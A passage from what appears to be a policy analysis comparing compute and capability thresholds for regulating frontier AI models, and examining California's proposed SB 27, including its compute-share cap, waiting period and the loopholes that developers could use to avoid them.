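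| Trigger | GPT-4.5 | Grok 4 | GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 10^25 operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A tenth of the largest known run | Yes | Yes | Yes, narrowly | No |
| Developer spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Score of at least 145 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10^25 operations, then a score of at least 145 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

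The two-stage rule handles OpenAI's models best. It would have released GPT-4.5 from the heavier duties after testing and kept GPT-5 under them. But it would not have required any testing of Kimi K2.5, which scored about as well as Grok 4. Lowering the compute filter to 4 × 10^24 operations would cover Kimi K2.5, but a run of that size costs only about $7 million, so many more developers would have to notify the government and run the tests.

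Whether that is acceptable depends on how small the first-stage duties are. A short notice and a set of standard tests might be tolerable for a firm that can spend $7 million on a training run, but an annual outside audit would be too much. Officials would need enough staff to read the results, and an American agency would still have to persuade a developer in Beijing to submit its results.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to this design. The American state laws have no second stage, so a developer can't use test results to remove a weak model from the rules, and officials can't use them to bring in a strong one.

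### California's SB 27

The newest proposal is California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026. It uses a compute threshold to decide who must report on and limit their use of compute. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

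SB 27 would define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's figure. The heaviest duties would apply to a "very large frontier developer", one that has trained at least one such model and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous 12 months. These developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The reports would also cover their models' capabilities and the results of employee surveys on how much AI helps with their work.

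*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two further duties that go well beyond reporting. The bill would cap the share of its compute that a developer can use for frontier research and development. After a frontier model's weights last changed, the developer would also have to wait before using the model to automate its own AI research, though it could serve the model to customers in the meantime. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

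A cap on the share of compute that a developer uses for research and training is less strict than a cap on the amount. OpenAI used about half of its compute for these purposes in 2025. Under a 25% cap, a developer with that split could comply by moving half of its research and training compute to serving customers, or by keeping all of it and tripling the compute that serves customers.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, so their criticisms carry some weight. They worry most about the threshold. The waiting period and the cap don't cover models below 10^25 operations, so a developer could do its research with a new, smaller model while it waited to use the large one. They think such a model could probably already outperform the older, larger models that the developer could use under a wait of several months.

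The evidence is mixed on how quickly a developer using less compute can match a frontier model. To match a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, a developer limited to 10^25 needs a 50-fold gain in efficiency. That would take about 20 months at Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain each year. But Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4's score after only six months, with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Grok 4 may have been an inefficient model, and public tests tend to overstate the abilities of open models, but the example shows that the loophole could matter even if the wait is fairly short.

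The money test has a similar weakness because it counts only spending on models above 10^25 operations. A firm could spend $3 billion on research in a year, put $2.2 billion of it into smaller models, and stay below the $1 billion trigger. It could train many models just under the line, since a run of 9 × 10^24 operations costs about $16 million in chip rental.

Developers could also influence the monthly figures. Lifland and colleagues point out that the bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a firm divides identical chips equally between research and customers, but serves its customers in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic it uses for research. By counting operations, it could report that research takes a third of its compute, even though research uses half the chips. Independent verification wouldn't begin until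 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the state would have no power to audit developers before then.

From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could further limit the pace of development or require developers to spend a minimum share of compute on reducing risk. It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. The office would have much more power than it does under SB 53, whose threshold only the legislature can change. The legislature begins work in earnest on 4 January 2027, so it would have less than three months to pass SB 27 before the cap and the waiting period are due to start on 1 April.
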